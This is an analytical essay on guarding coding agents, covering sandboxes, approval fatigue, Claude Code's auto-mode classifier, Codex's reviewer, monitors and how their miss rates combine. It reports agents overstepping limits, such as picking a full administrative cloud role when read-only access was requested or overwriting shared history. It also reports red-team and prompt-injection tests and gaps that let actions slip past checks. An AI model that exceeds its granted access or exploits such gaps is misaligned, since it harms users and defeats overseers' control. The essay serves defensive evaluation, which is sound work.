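- It would give the sandbox its own kernel, as Cowork does. It prefers gVisor to an ordinary container but considers it potentially weaker than a full virtual machine.
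- It would ask for approval every time an action breaks the rules. In Claude Code, approving a domain once allows it for the rest of the session.
- It would supply only the secrets needed for the current task, preferably through a broker that issues short-lived tokens. Copilot CLI's placeholders and the removal of secrets in Codex's cloud version both go some way towards this.
- It would delete or rebuild sandboxes regularly, so that old secrets and code don't pile up in them. The remote containers do this by design.

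The fourth recommendation is the most doubtful. Users already approve nearly all prompts, and asking more often may make them less careful. NVIDIA acknowledges this danger and hopes to keep prompts rare by allowing routine work in advance and banning the worst actions outright. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, which is some evidence that a firm boundary can replace many of them.

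### Why a filled cell doesn't prove a strong defence

Security teams have made coverage tables from ATT&CK for years, usually as charts that mark covered techniques in green. Feffer (2026) argues in *Beyond the Heatmap* that two organisations can both mark a technique green and have very different defences against it. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre within MITRE where Feffer works, has developed a way to measure those defences.

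The method starts from the different ways of carrying out a technique, which Feffer calls implementations. An intruder can create a scheduled job on Windows with several tools or by editing the system's settings directly, and each leaves different traces. If a technique has eight known implementations and a company's detection rules catch two, its coverage is 2/8, although the chart would show green. The centre then scores each rule on robustness, which is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid the signal, and precision, which is how well the signal separates attacks from harmless activity.

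The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has applied this to 144 published detection rules for Windows and to the behaviour of the hacking group Volt Typhoon. According to its *Blog Posts*, the Volt Typhoon study shows that high coverage of techniques can hide gaps in implementations and quality.

The idea of counting implementations also works well for sandboxes, even though they prevent actions and Feffer's measures are meant for detection. For example, the cell for start-up settings in Claude Code is marked "Covered" because a sandboxed command can't change the developer's shell settings. But the agent can also edit files with its own editing tool, ask to repeat a blocked command outside the sandbox, or use an MCP server that runs with the user's full access. The sandbox stops one of these four routes. Permission rules, the user or a classifier have to deal with the other three, and perhaps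 nothing does if the user has switched approvals off.

Sandboxes can also be judged by their robustness, and they compare well with most detection rules. An attacker can often avoid a rule that looks for a particular file name by choosing another name. But a ban on writing to the home folder applies to every program a sandboxed command starts, whatever the program is called. Network rules are less robust, as Cowork's failure showed.

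A sandbox with poor precision blocks harmless work, which can reduce its coverage over time. Anthropic lists common tools that don't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, including Docker, which runs containers, and most programs that connect to databases. It usually advises excluding such a command from the sandbox, so the command runs with the developer's full access. Some exclusions expose more than they appear to. Docker, for example, acts on workspace files that the agent can write. After a developer excludes Docker, the sandbox is still turned on, so a table like the one above would not change.

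## How well approval prompts, classifiers and monitors perform

Only approval prompts, classifiers and monitors can still catch a command that runs outside the sandbox or does its damage inside it. Prompts and classifiers act before the command runs, while monitors usually review the record afterwards.

A monitor's delay matters less for persistence than for credential theft. If the monitor reports a new login key or scheduled job the next morning, someone can still remove the key or job, perhaps before an attacker has used it, but nobody can get back a token that has already been sent to a stranger.

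### What each guard can notice

A change to the computer's start-up settings is fairly easy to judge. Few coding tasks need one, the command usually shows what it changes, and it is clear whether the user asked for it. Anthropic classes both these changes and disabling logs as actions that make a machine harder to defend, and its classifier blocks them by default. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex's automatic reviewer blocks searches for credentials and lasting changes that weaken security.

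Credential use within a task is harder to judge, because the same command can be right or wrong depending on what the user meant. In the online shop example, a guard would have to know what the token was for and how much "fix the deployment" covered, and neither appears in the command.

Excessive rights are easier to spot when the user specifies what access the task needs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an employee asking for read-only access to billing data. The agent chose a cloud role with full administrative control, and the classifier blocked the action because the role clearly exceeded the request.

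The table shows how well placed each guard is, judging by what it gets to see rather than by measured results.

| Technique family | Approval prompt | Classifier | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up settings, scheduled jobs, login keys | Good, if the person reads the command | Good | Good, and often early enough to undo the change |
| Instruction files and saved notes | Poor where edits need no approval | Poor where edits skip review | Fair, if it reads the new text |
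| Requests for higher rights | Good, if the person knows what the task needs | Good when the request is specific | Fair, but late |
| Searches for credentials | Fair | Good for shell commands, poor for plain file reads | Good, since it sees the whole search |
| A credential used within or just beyond the task | Best placed, since the person knows what they meant | Poor | Poor |
| Sending secrets out | Good, if the destination is visible | Good, if the destination is visible | Too late to prevent it |

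### Approval fatigue

Users are in theory the best judges of their own intentions, but approval prompts rely on users reading them. Anthropic found that users approved 93% of Claude Code's prompts, and by August 2026 it was reporting 97%.

People can approve nearly every prompt without being careless, because most prompts concern harmless commands that an attentive reviewer would also approve. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that Codex's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it examines. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of its individual permission requests, and this difference is better evidence of carelessness than a high approval rate alone.

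Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

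The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files or accounts at risk, so 13.6% may well understate what developers would catch on their own machines. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites older research in which repeated exposure to security warnings reduced people's attention, an effect psychologists call habituation.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers and found that 68% were very or extremely concerned about leaking secrets, but awareness of risk was not associated with more careful approval. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. For six of the seven types of action, developers of systems whose failure could injure people reported approving without close review *more* often than other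 developers did. These results are self-reported, and if anything I would expect developers to overstate how careful they are.

Many developers turn off approval prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, and that 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the user had approved a prompt that didn't show what the command would do to the files. Reading those prompts more carefully would not have helped, because a prompt to run a script doesn't show what is in the script.

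### How auto mode works

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with automated checks. Anthropic began making it the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. According to its documentation, auto mode is now the starting mode for terminal and Visual Studio Code sessions on every plan.

The first check is a probe that looks for signs of prompt injection in the web pages, files and tool results the agent reads. If it finds any, it adds a warning for the agent to distrust the material and return to the user's request.

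The second concerns what the agent does. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. Edits inside the project folder also skip review, on the reasoning that developers can inspect and reverse them later. The classifier reviews most of the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. Its fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons through whatever the first flagged.

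In the original design, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent therefore can't argue it into a bad decision, and text planted in a web page doesn't reach it. However, the classifier can't always tell where a detail came from. If an agent deletes a job by number, for example, the classifier may not be able to tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. OpenAI's reviewer does see tool output and the agent's visible messages, which gives it more context but also exposes it to whatever an attacker has written there.

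When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

According to Anthropic's configuration guide, users can override most rules by asking for the exact action, but a vague request, such as to tidy up a project, isn't enough. No request can override the rule against sending data to untrusted places. A rule that users can't override should work better against attacks like the emailed prompt, although Anthropic hasn't published a repeat of that exercise.

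### The March 2026 results

Anthropic first tested auto mode on three sets of actions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier.

| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by agents of Anthropic's staff | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

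The second stage makes the product usable, since few developers would tolerate having one in twelve ordinary actions blocked, but it also lets more harmful actions through.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm. The same difficulty arises when an agent uses a credential within a task. In both cases, the guard can detect what the agent is doing but not how much the user agreed to.

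The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 actions, with about nine misses, so its 95% confidence interval (Wilson method) is wide, at roughly 9% to 30%. The interval for data theft is about 4.4% to 7.3%, narrower because that set is much larger. The wider interval assumes that the 52 actions were a random sample of overeager behaviour, but the set leaves out actions that nobody noticed. If people and classifiers tend to overlook the same things, the real miss rate is higher.

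Anthropic called 17% a substantial improvement for developers who had switched off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who reviewed every action carefully before approving it. The experiment with paid testers, published five months later, suggests that few developers review actions that carefully.

### Manual and automatic approval compared

In that experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). Willison (2026) accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that this is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that the other 11% would still have run.

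Anthropic also compared the two methods in real use, looking at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review. It used only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and again for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. At a severity of 7 or more, which would include deleting rows from a live database, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

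These percentages describe flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often an ordinary session ends badly. Users also chose their own mode. A developer working on a live database might prefer manual approval because mistakes there can do serious damage, which would make manual sessions look worse. If the safety systems flagged attempts that the classifier then blocked, those sessions would add to auto mode's total without adding any harm. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions, so outsiders can't calculate a margin of error. The result agrees with the experiment, but it would be weak evidence on its own.

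### The 720-attempt test

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to run a prompt injection test. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, withheld them from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have led to irreversible harm, such as data theft or financial fraud.

| Product and model | With the automatic reviewer | With permission checks off |
|---|---|---|
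| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The results for Claude are weak evidence of how well auto mode works. The models resisted almost all the attacks even with checks off, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop. The test is better evidence for Codex's reviewer, which cut the attack success rate by more than two thirds.

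Some attacks could still work despite zero successes in 720 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate for these scenarios could be as high as about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario will often end the same way, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises the upper limit to about 4%. The attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas Gray Swan's adaptive attackers did far better after repeated attempts.

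Anthropic was assessing its own product and a competitor's. Trajectory Labs tested both through its own browser connection, which left out the protections in each company's browser extension. The text of the attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its maximum reasoning effort, so Anthropic did not handicap it in that respect. But OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published, which Anthropic acknowledges could change the results.

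Willison asked for more independent confirmation and later that month relayed an outside researcher's report of successful attacks on auto mode in small trials (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's documentation calls the classifier "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary". On that view, the sandbox or virtual machine is the security boundary, and the classifier only reduces how often anything tests that boundary. Willison and the researcher both conclude that unattended agents belong in a sandbox with limited network access and no accessible credentials.

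### Other measurements

Harder cases produce much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but left the target or the acceptable risk vague. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far, partly because 36.8% of all changes were edits inside the project, which the classifier never reviews. Among the actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of those that went too far and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, since they chose ambiguous requests on purpose.

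*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on the *SABER* benchmark (2026) by type of harm. SABER counts lasting changes to hooks or configuration as persistence, and unsafe elevation or weakened permissions as privilege escalation.

| Type of harm | No approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 20.4% | 16.7% |
| Privilege escalation | 14.3% | 8.6% |
| Unauthorised access | 21.6% | 9.5% |

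The improvement for persistence is about two tasks, which could easily be chance. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with other companies' models as both agent and classifier, and the runs without approval used different surrounding software. The table's results therefore reflect auto mode's design more than the product Anthropic sells.

OpenAI's figures for its own reviewer look better. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections, but all of these cases were synthetic. The reviewer also checks only requests to cross the sandbox's boundary, so it misses harmful edits inside the workspace.

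Anthropic's numbers have probably improved since March. In a two-week pilot, the safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic cases, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. The classifier's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had withheld some of the attacks from Anthropic, and the stronger version caught about half of the withheld attacks that the earlier version had missed.

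Miss rates for monitors are scarcer. OpenAI's 99.9% figure for its internal monitor is the share of traffic covered, not the share of bad actions caught. The nearest measurement comes from Wu and colleagues, who tested a system that shows the agent a summary of its file changes after each command and lets it undo them. In 102 tasks with hidden damage to files, the agent undid something in 66, and only three of those 66 ended in harm. On *SABER*, however, which includes credential leaks that can't be undone, slightly more tasks ended in harm with this system (21.2%) than with no approval (19.7%).

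### Why miss rates don't multiply

The share of harmful actions that both a classifier and a monitor miss is the classifier's miss rate multiplied by the monitor's miss rate on the actions the classifier missed. If the classifier misses 17% of harmful actions and the monitor misses 10%, multiplying the two rates gives 1.7%, but this is correct only if their errors are independent, meaning that the monitor does just as well on the actions the classifier missed as on all the others. If the monitor misses half of the actions the classifier missed, the pair misses 8.5%. At worst, the pair misses 10%, the same as the monitor alone.

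Anthropic's experiment with paid testers allows a direct check, because it reports how the person and auto mode each judged the same commands.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers missed 86.4% of the commands and auto mode missed 11.0%. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed 9.5% of the commands, but they both missed 10.4%. The difference is small only because the testers caught so few commands overall. They were less likely to catch the commands that auto mode missed, refusing 5.2% of those compared with 14.6% of the commands it blocked.

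Approval prompts, classifiers and monitors fail together when they depend on the same information. Wu and colleagues give the example of a routine build command that deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code in another, because the two projects define the command differently. A person, a classifier and a monitor that checks the command later all have the same harmless-looking text to judge.

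Wu and colleagues' remedy is to run each command first in a disposable copy of the workspace with no network, and have a model judge what changed. In their test with hidden damage, this blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks, and it wrongly blocked 1.0% of otherwise identical safe tasks. When the same model wasn't shown the changes, it blocked 61.8% of the safe tasks. A program that behaves differently on a later run could still get past this check, and they didn't test attackers who adapt.

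Anthropic tries to keep its two checks from making the same errors. The probe reads the outside text, and the classifier judges the resulting action without seeing that text, so wording that gets past the probe can't directly influence the classifier. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning may catch an agent whose actions look innocent, and the classifier may catch one that hides its reasoning. Anthropic gives no combined miss rate for any pair of these checks.

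A sandbox can't be persuaded to allow an action, so its errors are more likely to be independent of a guard's errors than a second guard's would be. This holds only while the guard has no power over the sandbox. In Codex, the automatic reviewer decides whether a command may leave the sandbox, so one mistaken approval defeats both defences. A company that wants two separate chances to stop an action needs some limits that no approval can lift.
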